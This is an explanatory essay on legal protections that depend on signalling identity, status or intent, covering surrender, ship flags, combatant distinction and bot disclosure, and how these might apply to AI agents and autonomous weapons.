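# Legal protections that depend on signalling identity and intent, and what they imply for AI agents

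## How a legal protection can depend on a signal

Some legal protections apply only to those who signal their identity, status or intention to others through a mark, gesture, message or record. The law of war protects a soldier who surrenders, provided the enemy can tell that he is surrendering. The law of the sea bars foreign navies from boarding a merchant ship as long as a state has the ship on its register. Other rules require a signal to protect whoever receives it, as when a business must tell its customers that they are talking to a machine. AI agents are software systems that browse, buy and send messages on someone's behalf with limited human direction. Signalling rules are now relevant to them because strangers who deal with an agent often cannot tell what they are dealing with or who sent it.

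When a soldier raises his hands to surrender, the troops facing him may no longer shoot him. According to the shipping news site MarineLink, Panama cancelled the flag of the supertanker M Sophia on 23 January 2025, and the US military intercepted it as a "stateless" vessel just under a year later. If a company's sales software telephones a customer and nothing in the call reveals that the caller is software, the company has broken any bot disclosure law that covers the call.

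Each case has a sender, a signal, a receiver and some treatment that follows from the signal. There is usually a penalty for faking the signal.

| | Surrender | A ship's flag | Bot disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The soldier | The ship, with its state of registration behind it | The business responsible for the software |
| Signal | Raised hands | A flag, backed by an entry in a state's register | A notice that the caller is a machine |
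| Receiver | Enemy troops | Foreign warships | The person on the line |
| Treatment that follows | No attack | No boarding on the high seas without the flag state's consent, with some exceptions | None that the receiver owes |
| Penalty | Liability for perfidy, if the soldier fakes surrender to kill, injure or capture | Loss of every flag, if the ship switches between flags for convenience | A sanction for silence as well as for a lie |

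The receiver of a signal has duties too. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker knows to be hors de combat, which means out of the fight through capture, incapacity or surrender. It gives the same protection to anyone who "in the circumstances, should be recognized" as such (International Committee of the Red Cross, *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 2010). The receiver must therefore notice and respect a signal that it ought to see. A soldier who fires because he did not bother to look has no excuse, but one who fires into smoke at a man he could not have seen has probably done nothing unlawful.

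The law prohibits only some kinds of deception in war. Article 37 permits camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as ruses of war, but prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means inviting his trust in a legal protection with intent to betray that trust. Camouflage misleads the enemy about where a soldier is, while a soldier who raises his hands and then draws a pistol misleads the enemy about what the enemy owes him. The enemy will then be slower to believe the next man who raises his hands. According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, the red cross emblem similarly loses value, both then and later, when someone displays it after losing the right to do so. At sea, the faker loses the protection itself. McLaughlin (2026) explains in *A Law of the Sea Assessment of the U.S. boarding* that a ship that sails under two or more flags as convenience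 dictates cannot claim any of them, and other states may treat it as having no nationality.

A surrendering soldier and a registered ship signal for their own benefit, and the receiver then owes them a duty. With bot disclosure, the business that makes or runs the machine has the duty, and the benefit goes to the person who hears the notice, who owes nothing in return and may hang up. A soldier who wants to live will make his signal as plain as he can, so lawmakers mainly have to deal with fake signals. But a company that loses sales when customers learn they are talking to software has a reason not to tell them, so lawmakers have to punish nondisclosure.

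Article 44 requires fighters to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack and the preparations for it, for the stated purpose of protecting civilians. Fighters also have a stake in complying, because one who fails to meet even the Article's minimum requirement of carrying his arms openly loses the right to be a prisoner of war if he is captured.

### Signals that create a status and signals that reveal it

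What happens when a signal is missing depends on whether it made the status or only displayed it.

A constitutive signal creates the legal status, which does not exist without it. For example, a soldier who is unhurt, armed and free may be attacked at any time, even while retreating. Under Article 41 he becomes hors de combat, and so protected from attack, once he "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A decision to surrender does not protect him if he keeps it to himself.

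An evidentiary signal shows a legal status that exists with or without it. The red cross on a field hospital is the standard example. The identification rules annexed to Additional Protocol I "do not in and of themselves establish the right to protection", and attacking an unmarked hospital is as unlawful as attacking a marked one. Armies sometimes leave the emblem off on purpose. According to Chatham House, they do this because a marked medical post can reveal the position of camouflaged units nearby, and because some forces have come to fear that the emblem draws fire. After Taliban attacks on medical vehicles and staff in Afghanistan, the Danish contingent recommended that medical personnel not display it. Going without the emblem did not reduce their legal protection. D'Cunha and Vignati (2026), both advisers at the ICRC, compare the emblem to a lighthouse in *IHL's lighthouse navigating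 towards a digital emblem* because it makes an otherwise invisible protection visible, and they add that the physical emblems are not shields.

Legal protection does not always keep a hospital safe. Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Distinctive or protective emblems, signs and signals* describes how, in Syria after 2011, hospitals in opposition territory went without the emblem and many were attacked. Many national laws let the defence ministry decide who may use the emblem in wartime, which in a civil war leaves out hospitals on the rebel side. It is hard to know whether the missing emblem caused any of these attacks, because an attacker who wants to hit hospitals can use the emblem to find them. The Guide also notes that a hospital without the emblem can notify the warring parties that it is a hospital. An attacker who has received that notice cannot use the missing emblem as an excuse.

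Ordinary civilians have default protection, which a person or thing has without signalling anything. Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone outside the listed categories of fighters, and an attacker who is in doubt must treat the person as a civilian. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. The Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that there is no distinctive sign for civilians as such, and that commanders must instead positively identify a military target. A compulsory civilian badge would probably make civilians less safe, because anyone who lost the badge would start to look like a target.

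So the choice between these arrangements partly determines who bears the risk when communication fails. Where the signal creates the protection, much of the risk stays with the sender. An enemy who shoots a surrendering man commits no crime if nobody could have seen his raised hands. Default protection shifts the risk to the attacker, who must establish what he is aiming at before he fires. An unmarked medic is legally protected in that case, but may still be shot by someone who makes an honest mistake.

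One legal regime can contain more than one kind of signal. Registration is constitutive, meaning that it gives a ship its nationality. The flag at the stern is only evidence of that registration, and repainting it mid-voyage has no legal effect, as the commentator Jen Parker observes in a passage that McLaughlin quotes.

### Identity, status and intent

Signals also differ in whether they convey identity, status or intent. Identity is who the sender is and who answers for it. Status is the legal category the sender belongs to, and intent is what the sender will do next. Familiar signals often convey two of these together, which makes them easy to confuse, but many signals convey only one.

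A combatant who raises his hands shows the enemy that he means to stop fighting, without revealing his name, rank or unit. The gesture makes him hors de combat, but not yet a prisoner of war. Michael Cottier, in a legal commentary that the Case Matrix Network quotes, writes that a surrendering combatant gains prisoner-of-war status only when he comes into the enemy's power. Until then, the ban on attacking people who are hors de combat protects him.

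A red cross on a roof conveys a hospital's status but not whose hospital it is. A ship's registration conveys identity, since a warship's crew can learn from it which state is responsible for the vessel, but not where the ship will go next. Bot disclosure conveys status in its most minimal form, since people learn from it only that the caller is a machine, not whose machine it is or what its owner wants.

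The annex to Additional Protocol I shows how a designer can add status, identity and intent to a signal separately. A medical aircraft may show a flashing blue light, at a recommended sixty to a hundred flashes a minute, to convey its status, and no other aircraft may use this light. A medical transport can also send a radio message in English with its call sign, its position, the number and type of vehicles, the intended route, and the expected times of departure and arrival. The call sign conveys identity and the route conveys intent. The identity card for civilian medical staff conveys identity and status, but not intent. It has the holder's name and photograph, a signature or thumbprint, the capacity in which the holder is entitled to protection, and the stamp of the competent authority. The stamp gives a sceptical reader an authority's assurance, so the reader doesn't have to rely on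 the holder alone.

These elements also go out of date at different speeds. A name seldom changes. A status can lapse in an afternoon, as when somebody loads an ambulance with ammunition. Intent can reverse in a second, so a signal of intent protects a person only while their conduct matches it. A man who surrenders and then reaches for his rifle loses the protection he had just gained.

### The treaties and whom they bind

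The Hague Regulations of 1907, an annex to a convention on land warfare, are the oldest relevant text. They set out who counts as a lawful belligerent, protect the bearer of a flag of truce and forbid killing an enemy who has surrendered. They are still in force. The later Geneva law on civilians supplements them and does not replace them, according to a French-language summary on the Bruxelles2 site (2022). The Nuremberg tribunal treated the Regulations as customary law, which binds even states that never signed them.

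The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect the wounded and sick on land, the wounded, sick and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians. D'Cunha and Vignati count 196 parties, practically every state in the world. Additional Protocol I, in force since December 1978, adds the detailed rules on surrender, perfidy and civilian status. It has fewer parties (169 in April 2010, according to the ICRC edition), and the United States has signed but never ratified it. Many of its rules still bind non-parties as customary law.

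All these treaties bind states and, through them, their soldiers, who can be personally prosecuted for the gravest breaches. The Protocol and most of the Conventions apply to wars between states. Fewer rules cover civil wars. They still forbid ordering that there be no survivors, but a state can try its own rebels merely for having fought.

The main treaty for ships is the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), in force since November 1994. Each state sets its own conditions for registering ships, and a ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it is entitled to fly. That state, the flag state, has jurisdiction over the ship and the right to protect it. Article 110 bars a warship from boarding a foreign merchant ship on the high seas unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect one of a few things, including piracy, slave trading and lack of nationality. McLaughlin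 explains that lack of nationality is included because no state would otherwise have enough jurisdiction to deal with wrongdoing on a stateless ship. The United States has not joined this convention either, but McLaughlin notes wide agreement that it reflects customary law that binds the United States too. Under Article 110, reasonable suspicion that the M Sophia had no nationality was enough to justify boarding it. MarineLink reports that the United States goes further and holds that a stateless ship can be seized.

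### What an AI agent is, and how the law treats it

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses the term "AI agent" for an AI system that can plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. A plain language model writes text on request, and the user takes any action that follows. An agent can take an open-ended goal, such as a piece of market research, then plan the work and carry it out using search engines, spreadsheets and other software. OpenAI's Operator, an early example released in January 2025, ordered groceries and booked flights by typing, clicking and scrolling in a web browser, much as a human customer would. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts.

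Despite the name, an AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American common law, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and Kolt reports an apparent consensus behind that view. However, the *Restatement* qualifies its position with "at present" and cites only one article in support. Some of the scholars Kolt surveys argue that a program doing a human agent's job should get the same legal treatment, while others reply that agency law would only add confusion. A possible compromise is to treat the case for agency law as stronger the more autonomous the software is. But applying agency law to software would not by itself give the software rights.

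For now, when an AI agent sends a signal, the legal consequences fall on people and organisations, usually its principal. Maritime law has a similar arrangement. A tanker has a nationality and some immunity from boarding, but the right to object belongs to its flag state, which can waive it by consenting to a boarding. If a law barred websites from turning away AI agents that identify themselves properly, the right to complain about a breach would likewise belong to the principal.

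## Combatant status and the duty to look like a combatant

A soldier who kills an enemy soldier in battle has normally committed no crime, while a civilian who did the same could be tried for murder. The soldier has combatant status, which entitles him to fight and bars an enemy who captures him from punishing him for it. *Enemy-Controlled Battlespace* (Mačák and Schmitt, 2018) states that this immunity covers deliberately killing enemy fighters and, in some situations, launching an attack that is certain to harm civilians incidentally. It does not cover war crimes, so a soldier who shot prisoners can be tried for the shooting even if he is now a prisoner of war himself.

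The captor may hold a prisoner of war until active hostilities end, without a hearing or any reason specific to that prisoner. The purpose is to keep him out of the fighting, not to punish him. The prisoner cannot waive his rights, because the law still treats him as a soldier of his country.

In exchange, the enemy may attack a combatant at almost any time because of his status alone. According to the ICRC's online casebook, virtually all members of the armed forces are combatants, including cooks but not medical and religious personnel. An army cook is therefore a lawful target, while a civilian caterer who supplies the same barracks is not.

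Combatant status exists only in wars between states. The ICRC explains that governments have kept it out of the law on civil wars mainly because they do not want to give anyone a right to fight them. A rebel therefore gets no immunity even if he wears a uniform.

### The four conditions

Article 4A of the Third Geneva Convention lists the people who become prisoners of war on capture. It begins with a state's regular armed forces and attaches no conditions to them. Article 4A(2) adds militias and resistance movements that belong to a state at war, provided they meet four conditions that go back to the Hague Regulations of 1907:

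1. A person responsible for his subordinates commands them.
2. They have "a fixed distinctive sign recognizable at a distance".
3. They carry their arms openly.
4. They conduct their operations in accordance with the laws and customs of war.

Only two of the four conditions, wearing a distinctive sign and carrying arms openly, are signals. The other two concern whether someone is responsible for the group and whether the enemy can expect it to act lawfully. Truth Hounds, a Ukrainian human rights organisation, notes that those two apply to the unit as a whole and not to each fighter.

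The duty to be distinguishable applies to both a resistance movement and its individual members. If the movement as a whole wears no sign, none of its members qualifies for combatant status, not even one who wears an armband. If the movement does wear a sign, a member who takes his off before an attack loses his status, but his comrades keep theirs.

Article 4A(6) makes an exception for a *levée en masse*, in which inhabitants of unoccupied territory spontaneously take up arms as the enemy approaches, without having had time to form regular units. They must carry their arms openly and respect the laws of war, but they need no commander or distinctive sign, since farmers who pick up rifles on the morning of an invasion have no insignia to put on. The exception ends once they have had time to organise.

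### The relaxed rule and the American objection

Additional Protocol I replaced these categories with a broader one. Any organised armed group counts as part of a state's armed forces if its command is responsible to that state and it has an internal disciplinary system that enforces the laws of war. Article 44 still requires the group's members to distinguish themselves from civilians, which they usually do by their clothing.

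The controversial part is the second sentence of Article 44(3), which covers situations where, because of the nature of the hostilities, a fighter "cannot so distinguish himself". In those situations, he remains a combatant if he carries his arms openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see him deploying for an attack. For example, a guerrilla in an occupied city could walk towards a checkpoint in ordinary clothes, with his rifle hidden until the soldiers there could see him. Conduct that meets these conditions is also not perfidy.

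The treaty does not specify when a fighter "cannot" distinguish himself. The ICRC casebook gives occupied territory and wars of national liberation as examples. Mačák and Schmitt instead propose testing whether the enemy controls the battlespace, and they expect such situations to become more common as fighting moves into cities.

A captured fighter who failed to meet even the minimum requirement for distinguishing himself from civilians loses his immunity and can stand trial for acts of war. The ICRC adds that he must still receive protections equivalent to those of a prisoner of war.

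The United States decided in 1986 not to ratify the Protocol (ILA American Branch, 2015). In a letter to the Senate of 29 January 1987, President Reagan objected that it would give combatant status to irregular forces that neither distinguished themselves from civilians in the traditional way nor otherwise complied with the laws of war. He wrote that this "would endanger civilians among whom terrorists and other irregulars attempt to conceal themselves" (Reagan Library, 1987). Another objection, made in a memo against ratification in the National Security Archive, was that guerrillas would often have a better legal status than regular soldiers.

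Reagan was right that the Protocol relaxes the rule on signs. His point about the laws of war is weaker, since a group without a disciplinary system to enforce those laws does not qualify for combatant status. Israel also opposed the provision, and Mačák and Schmitt conclude that the exception is not customary law, although the basic duty to distinguish oneself is. A guerrilla who carries a rifle openly but wears no uniform might therefore be a prisoner of war in a conflict between two parties to the Protocol, but be prosecuted for fighting in a conflict with the United States.

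### When the sign is missing

In 1942 German submarines secretly landed military personnel on the American coast with orders to destroy war industries. Quimbee's *Ex parte Quirin*, a case summary for law students, records that they removed their uniforms and carried explosives, fuses and timing devices. The United States put them before a military commission, and they challenged its authority. The US Supreme Court (1942) ruled against them, holding that the enemy may capture and detain both lawful and unlawful combatants, but that unlawful combatants also face military trial "for acts which render their belligerency unlawful".

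These men belonged to a regular army, but that did not protect them once they had taken off its uniform. But according to Syracuse University's *Ex parte Quirin*, the justices rushed out their order on 31 July, the executions followed a week later, and the full opinion appeared only in the autumn. By then the Court could hardly have found the trial unlawful without admitting that it had wrongly allowed the executions.

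Lawyers also disagree about what the saboteurs' offence was. The Supreme Court treated their conduct as a violation of the law of war. According to the ICRC casebook, the law of war does not prohibit such people from fighting, but leaves states free to punish them under domestic law. On that view, a fighter without a uniform loses his defence, but the lack of a uniform is not itself a crime.

In *Military Prosecutor v Kassem*, one defendant claimed to have had the signs of combatant status that the German saboteurs discarded. The defendants belonged to the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine. According to POV, an American documentary series, Israeli forces captured them in a firefight after they secretly crossed the border from Jordan with weapons and explosives. In April 1969, an Israeli military court in Ramallah heard their claim to be prisoners of war. The judgment, reproduced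 in ICRC's *Israel, Military Prosecutor v. Kassem and Others*, records one man's testimony that when captured he was wearing military dress and carrying a pass from the Front with his name and serial number.

The court held that irregular fighters must belong to a state that is party to the war. Jordan was such a state, but it had outlawed the Front and used force against it, so no government accepted responsibility for what the Front did. The judges wrote that "he who adorns himself with peacock's feathers does not thereby become a peacock". They added that even if an illegal organisation could qualify, the claim would fail because the Front had attacked civilians at a Jerusalem market and the Tel Aviv bus station. They also held it against the defendants that they had civilian clothes among their belongings.

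The ICRC casebook would make the test of belonging easier to meet by accepting a tacit agreement. A group would pass this test if it claimed to be fighting on a state's behalf and the state did not reject the claim. The Front would probably still have failed, given how Jordan had treated it.

The Taliban controlled most of Afghanistan when the United States attacked in October 2001, so their status depended more on whether they looked like an army than on whether they had a state. The US Department of Justice's *Status of Taliban Forces Under Article 4 of the Third Geneva Convention* (2002), an opinion by Assistant Attorney General Jay Bybee, concluded that they failed three of the four conditions because they had no proper chain of command, did not follow the laws of war, and fought in everyday clothes. Bybee dismissed the black turbans that some wore as a coincidence. He accepted that they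 carried arms openly but thought this meant little, because many other Afghans did too.

That last point is also a problem for the relaxed rule of Article 44(3), because carrying arms openly distinguishes a fighter only where civilians do not normally carry guns.

An obvious reply to Bybee was that the Taliban were Afghanistan's regular armed forces, to which Article 4A attaches no express conditions. He answered that the four conditions were already part of the meaning of "armed forces", because otherwise a government could excuse its spies from wearing uniform by enrolling them in the army. An older ICRC commentary supported him, explaining that the drafters saw no need to list the conditions for regular forces because such forces already met them. But this can be read as a description of regular armies rather than a test an army must pass before any of its soldiers are protected. The ICRC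 casebook describes applying the requirement collectively to regular forces as controversial.

Under Article 5 of the Convention, if "any doubt" arises about whether a captured fighter belongs to one of the listed categories, he has the Convention's protection until "a competent tribunal" has determined his status. Bybee advised that the president could remove the doubt by determining the status of the Taliban as a group, which would make tribunals unnecessary. President Bush then determined, in a memorandum that the ACLU has published, that the Taliban detainees were unlawful combatants.

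This is the weakest part of the opinion, because a finding about the Taliban's clothing and command cannot establish whether a particular captive belonged to the Taliban. Bybee acknowledged that the Defense Department had previously presumed captives to be prisoners of war until a tribunal decided otherwise. Even the Kassem court, which had little sympathy for the defendants, invited them to testify about their status and held that unprivileged fighters are entitled to have the decisive facts established in judicial proceedings.

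### The civilian, who need wear nothing

Civilians need no sign, because Article 50(1) of Protocol I requires that anyone whose status is in doubt be presumed a civilian. The American memo against ratification called this presumption unworkable. The presumption means the enemy must hold fire on such a person before capture. After capture, Article 5 of the Third Geneva Convention requires the enemy to treat him as a prisoner of war.

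| | Soldier in uniform | Fighter captured while attacking without a sign or open arms | Civilian who stays out of the fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the enemy attack him? | Yes, until he is hors de combat | Yes, while he is fighting | No |
| May a captor try him for fighting? | No | Yes | He has not fought |
| What is he in enemy hands? | A prisoner of war | Not a prisoner of war, though Protocol I requires equivalent protections | A protected civilian |

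The middle column is the most contested. The ICRC casebook argues that a fighter who fails the tests for combatant status must be a civilian, because the treaties define civilians as everyone who is not a combatant. If so, his enemies may attack him only while he takes a direct part in hostilities, and the Fourth Geneva Convention, which covers civilians, protects him after capture. The Convention still allows his captors to punish him for fighting and to detain him for imperative security reasons.

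Defenders of a third category, the "unlawful combatant", reply that this rewards people for breaking the rules. A uniformed soldier can be targeted while he sleeps, and they don't see why a fighter in civilian clothes should be better protected. But an army can usually identify a soldier by objective criteria that he won't deny, whereas deciding whether someone belongs to an armed group or will be dangerous in future requires an individual inquiry. A captor who could place people in a category that neither Convention covers could also easily evade both.

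### Does the duty protect civilians?

The usual justification for making fighters identify themselves is that it protects civilians. The argument assumes that soldiers will spare people who look like civilians only if they can expect those people not to attack them, and that fighters who dress as civilians destroy that expectation. It also assumes that fighters are more likely to wear a sign if the law grants them immunity and prisoner-of-war status for doing so, and withdraws both when they hide.

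The first two premises are hard to dispute. A patrol that has just lost men to a gunman in a market will be more suspicious of the people in the next market. The third premise is less certain, because a guerrilla who expects to be killed within the week if he wears a uniform has little reason to value a promise about how the enemy will treat him if he is captured.

Weaker states objected that the duty suits rich armies. By the ICRC's account of the negotiations, powerful and well-equipped states wanted a strict definition of clearly identified combatants, while weaker ones wanted to be able to keep fighting after the enemy had taken their territory. Fighting under occupation is practically impossible for people who must identify themselves all the time. Wearing a uniform adds little risk for a soldier with armour and air support but can be fatal for a resistance fighter under constant surveillance.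 Mačák and Schmitt observe that better surveillance has made concealment more valuable to everyone.

One can reply that the duty was meant to protect the civilians among whom the fighters hide, often the weaker side's own population, and not to make the fight fair. This reply justifies requiring fighters to be recognisable around the time of an attack, when a mistake is most likely to kill somebody, but not requiring them to wear a uniform at all hours. The basic rule in Article 44(3) does not require a uniform at all hours either.

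It also does not settle how severe the penalty should be. If a captured guerrilla will go to prison for fighting, however carefully he fought, he has less reason to obey the other rules. The exception in Article 44(3) preserves some incentive by requiring a signal that he can realistically give. But the American objection has force here, because a rifle that becomes visible moments before the shooting may not give civilians much protection.

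### Commandos in civilian clothes

Regular armies' special forces sometimes operate behind enemy lines in local dress, and Bybee's reasoning about the Taliban applies equally to them. He quoted a US Army publication by Geoffrey Corn and Michael Smidt, who thought it unreasonable that a regular soldier could operate in civilian clothing when a militiaman could not. They thought such a soldier would probably lose his immunity and face charges as a spy or illegal combatant. Howard Levie, a leading scholar of the subject, likewise wrote that a soldier caught on a sabotage mission in civilian clothes deserves no better treatment than a civilian saboteur.

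The law is less settled than these quotations suggest. Ingrid Detter, whom Bybee also quoted, agreed with the result but conceded that no treaty text requires regular soldiers to wear uniform. Anthony Rogers, in a passage that Mačák and Schmitt cite, went further, arguing that under customary law someone who qualifies as a prisoner of war keeps that status even if he failed to distinguish himself. Most authorities disagree with him. A government that sends out commandos in civilian clothes should expect the enemy to treat them under the same rule it applies to captured guerrillas. Commandos who pose as civilians in order to kill may also commit perfidy.

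### Whether a machine can be a combatant

An uncrewed aircraft could meet some of the four conditions, since it can bear a painted mark and carry its missiles openly. But combatant status consists of immunities and liabilities that make sense only for people. No court would try a drone for murder, so a drone does not need immunity. An army that captures one has captured equipment, which it does not have to return when the war ends. The enemy may also destroy a drone as a military object, whatever its status. Protocol I further requires armed forces to have an internal disciplinary system, which presupposes members whom a commander can command and punish.

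An uncrewed or AI-controlled system is therefore better seen as a means of warfare, however much it does by itself. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* takes this approach to autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human input once activated. These include the missile-defence guns that navies have used for decades. On this account, the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants regulates how people use weapons, so a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a crowded area may break the law even if using the same weapon in an empty desert would be lawful.

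Even when a system chooses its own targets, a human decided where to deploy it, and the law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. One could argue that the system has taken over the fighter's role because no human decides on the particular attack, but calling it a combatant would mostly let the commander shift blame to it.

Machines can, however, detect a fighter's signal. *Bombs, Bots* reports that they can already match a person's clothing to an enemy uniform, which would let a weapon attack only people who wear one. This method works badly against an enemy without uniforms, so a fighter who doesn't mark himself may endanger nearby civilians when the attacker is a machine, just as he may when the attacker is human.

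Marking the machine itself would serve a different purpose from marking a combatant. States must mark their warships, but the marks don't give a ship prisoner-of-war status. An unmarked drone likewise has no such status to lose, so any penalty for leaving off the mark has to fall on the people or the state that sent it.

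## Surrender and the flag of truce

Armed forces may attack an enemy combatant at almost any time, but Article 41 of Additional Protocol I requires them to stop once he clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided he abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. Rule 47 of the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law states the same rule with the same conditions. The study found that it also applies in civil wars, so government troops may not attack a rebel who surrenders. The rule also covers people left defenceless by wounds or unconsciousness, who may be unable to signal anything.

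Armies have not always had a duty to spare enemies who surrendered. *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* (Buchan, 2018) recounts that Roman commanders could do as they pleased with people who gave themselves up. Medieval knights had to accept surrender from other knights, but not from common soldiers or non-Christians, and not after storming a city that had refused to surrender. In 1863 the Lieber Code, which President Lincoln issued to the Union army, forbade troops to "refuse quarter", meaning to kill enemies who surrendered. By about 1900 most legal writers recognised a general duty to spare them.

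Buchan justifies the duty on the grounds that killing someone who has left the fight is militarily unnecessary and an affront to human dignity. He adds that without a guarantee of safety, soldiers would have no incentive to surrender and would fight to the death.

The treaties contain little about what a soldier must actually do to surrender. Buchan fills the gap with three questions, which he draws mostly from the manuals that states issue to their armed forces:

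1. Has the person done something that clearly shows he no longer intends to fight?
2. Could the enemy reasonably have noticed it in the circumstances?
3. Has the person submitted unconditionally to his captor's authority?

He calls his conclusions tentative, because few reported incidents have forced states to spell out the rule.

### What counts as a clear gesture

A person who wants to surrender must communicate that intention. An attacker does not have to invite surrender first, however hopeless the enemy's position. The treaty makes one exception, for an airman who parachutes from an aircraft in distress. Nobody may attack him during his descent, and if he lands in enemy territory, he must be given a reasonable chance to surrender unless he is plainly engaging in a hostile act. Human rights law may also require government forces in a civil war to give a rebel the chance to surrender when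 they already control the situation and could arrest him, but Buchan considers the law on this unclear.

Retreat does not count as surrender. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces kept firing on Iraqi troops who were in clear retreat near the Kuwaiti border. When critics objected, the US Department of Defense replied that retreating troops remain dangerous. It cited the march out of the Chosin Reservoir in North Korea in 1950, when a Marine-led force outnumbered four to one defeated two Chinese armies while withdrawing. The ICRC also accepts that the law allows attacks on a retreating enemy.

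On land, the most widely accepted way to surrender is to lay down one's weapons and raise one's hands. A soldier taken by surprise may not have time to lay down his weapons, so the official commentary on Article 41 accepts that he can surrender by raising his hands while still armed. This is sensible because he cannot fire a rifle on his shoulder with both hands in the air, and reaching for it to put it down would look far more threatening.

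A tank crew cannot signal surrender by laying down its main weapon, as a soldier can with a rifle. Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute (2023), in *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, a study for the Geneva security institute DCAF, suggest that the commander turn the main gun away from the enemy and have the crew climb out. Once outside, the crew can raise their hands like anyone else.

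Surrender is harder for pilots, because a pilot who stays in his aircraft has neither laid down his arms nor lost his means of defence. Jasutis and colleagues recommend that he announce his surrender by radio, jettison his weapons and lower his landing gear, but they find no universally accepted signal for aircrew. The commentary on the Protocol, which Buchan quotes, however, describes waggling the wings while opening the cockpit as generally accepted. Few pilots could do this in a modern jet at speed, and an enemy pilot who had never learned the convention might mistake the waggle for a manoeuvre. Parachuting is probably safer for most aircrew. Warships have a better-known convention of lowering the flag to surrender.

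### Korbely v. Hungary

In *Korbely v. Hungary* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights considered a gesture that could have meant surrender or attack. On 26 October 1956, during the Hungarian Revolution, Captain János Korbely led about fifteen officers to retake a police station in Tata from insurgents. In the yard, his men aimed their sub-machine guns at five insurgents. One of the five, István Balázs, said that the group was unarmed. A captive policeman then said that the insurgents' leader, Tamás Kaszás, had a gun, and Balázs asked Kaszás to hand it over. Kaszás and Korbely began to quarrel, though the subject is unknown. Then Kaszás reached into his coat and drew a handgun. Korbely ordered his men to fire and shot Kaszás dead himself.

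After the fall of communism, Hungarian courts convicted Korbely of a crime against humanity and sentenced him to five years in prison. The conviction depended on Kaszás having been out of the fight when he died. The European Court disagreed by eleven votes to six. It held that a fighter has to signal his intention to surrender "in a clear and unequivocal way", normally by putting down his weapons and raising his hands, and at a minimum by raising his hands. Kaszás had hidden his gun, and when the soldiers learned of it he argued instead of clearly signalling surrender. The Court also doubted that the Hungarian courts had established the other elements of a crime against humanity, and it concluded that Korbely could not have foreseen that his act was one.

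The Hungarian Supreme Court had instead interpreted the same movement as Kaszás handing the gun over. It reasoned that Korbely knew this because he was standing a few metres away and must have heard Balázs's request. Loucaides (2008), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Loucaides*, found this reasonable, because it would have been suicide for Kaszás to attack men who already had sub-machine guns trained on him. Lorenzen, Tulkens and colleagues (2008), in *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Lorenzen, Tulkens, Zagrebelsky, Fura-Sandström and Popović*, objected that the majority had replaced the national courts' findings of fact with its own on a "flimsy, uncertain basis".

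The dissenters may well be right about what Kaszás intended. But taking a pistol out of a coat to hand it over looks the same as taking it out to fire, and Korbely had perhaps a second to decide which Kaszás was doing. Kaszás could have removed the doubt by raising his hands and letting a soldier take the gun from his pocket.

The judgment is weaker authority for the idea that soldiers may fire whenever a gesture is ambiguous. The judges were deciding whether a state could punish Korbely for something he could not have known was a crime against humanity, so uncertainty in the law worked in his favour. Their reasoning about Kaszás also does not excuse the rest of the shooting, in which Korbely's men killed two more people and wounded others. The majority did not consider those victims because the Hungarian courts had concentrated on Kaszás. Loucaides thought this indefensible, since the others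 had not drawn guns.

### Whether the enemy could have noticed

A clear gesture still gives no protection if the enemy could not reasonably have noticed it. Buchan asks what a reasonable combatant would have seen in the same circumstances. He would not expect soldiers attacking at speed and at night to notice raised hands. But a commander who has the enemy pinned down at long range may have to use binoculars or night-vision goggles before attacking, if he has them to hand and the delay does not compromise his military objectives. Better equipment therefore makes it harder for a commander to claim that he did not see a surrender.

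In the 1991 Gulf War, American tanks fitted with plough blades broke through the Iraqi defences, then turned and filled in the trenches, burying soldiers who had tried to surrender. An official American report defended this by arguing that a soldier who fights until the last possible moment takes the risk that his opponents may not see his surrender, may not recognise it, or may find it difficult or impossible to halt their assault.

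The side that had filled in the trenches wrote the report in its own defence, and the report combines two different excuses. A tank crew that could not reasonably have seen the raised hands has a good defence under Article 41, but a crew that saw them and drove on because stopping was difficult needs a further argument.

### Whether acceptance must be feasible

That argument comes from the US Department of Defense's law of war manual. Under the manual, a surrender makes a person hors de combat only if the other side can feasibly accept it, meaning that taking him into custody must be practical and safe. Jasutis and colleagues describe two of its examples. In one, the crew of an anti-aircraft gun shoot at an enemy aircraft, then raise their hands seconds before a second aircraft attacks. In the other, a soldier in the middle of an infantry assault throws down his weapon fifty metres from the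 enemy's position while the rest of his unit keeps charging. On the American view, the enemy cannot feasibly accept the surrender in either case, so the men remain lawful targets. However, American doctrine does not allow troops to refuse a surrender merely because guarding and caring for prisoners would be a burden.

There is a good case for this condition. The law protects people who surrender because they are no longer a threat, and custody is usually what makes that certain. If nobody can collect the gun crew, they can lower their hands as soon as the second aircraft has passed and open fire on a third. They would then have had the law's protection for a few seconds without giving up anything. The defenders facing the infantry assault could not safely take custody either, because they would have to leave cover to take one man prisoner while his comrades were still shooting. New Zealand's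 manual contains a milder version of the idea, under which surrendering troops do not dictate when and where they surrender, and their opponents may make them wait for a lull in the fighting.

Jasutis and colleagues reply that Article 41 contains no such condition. A soldier who has clearly expressed his intention to surrender is hors de combat from that moment, whether or not anyone can come and get him. In their example, several soldiers leave a trench fifty metres away, lay down their weapons and raise their hands while others in the trench keep firing. The men who surrendered could die in the crossfire without anyone having broken the law, but nobody is allowed to aim at them. Their position is like that of a wounded man lying between the lines, whom medics will reach only when it is safe.

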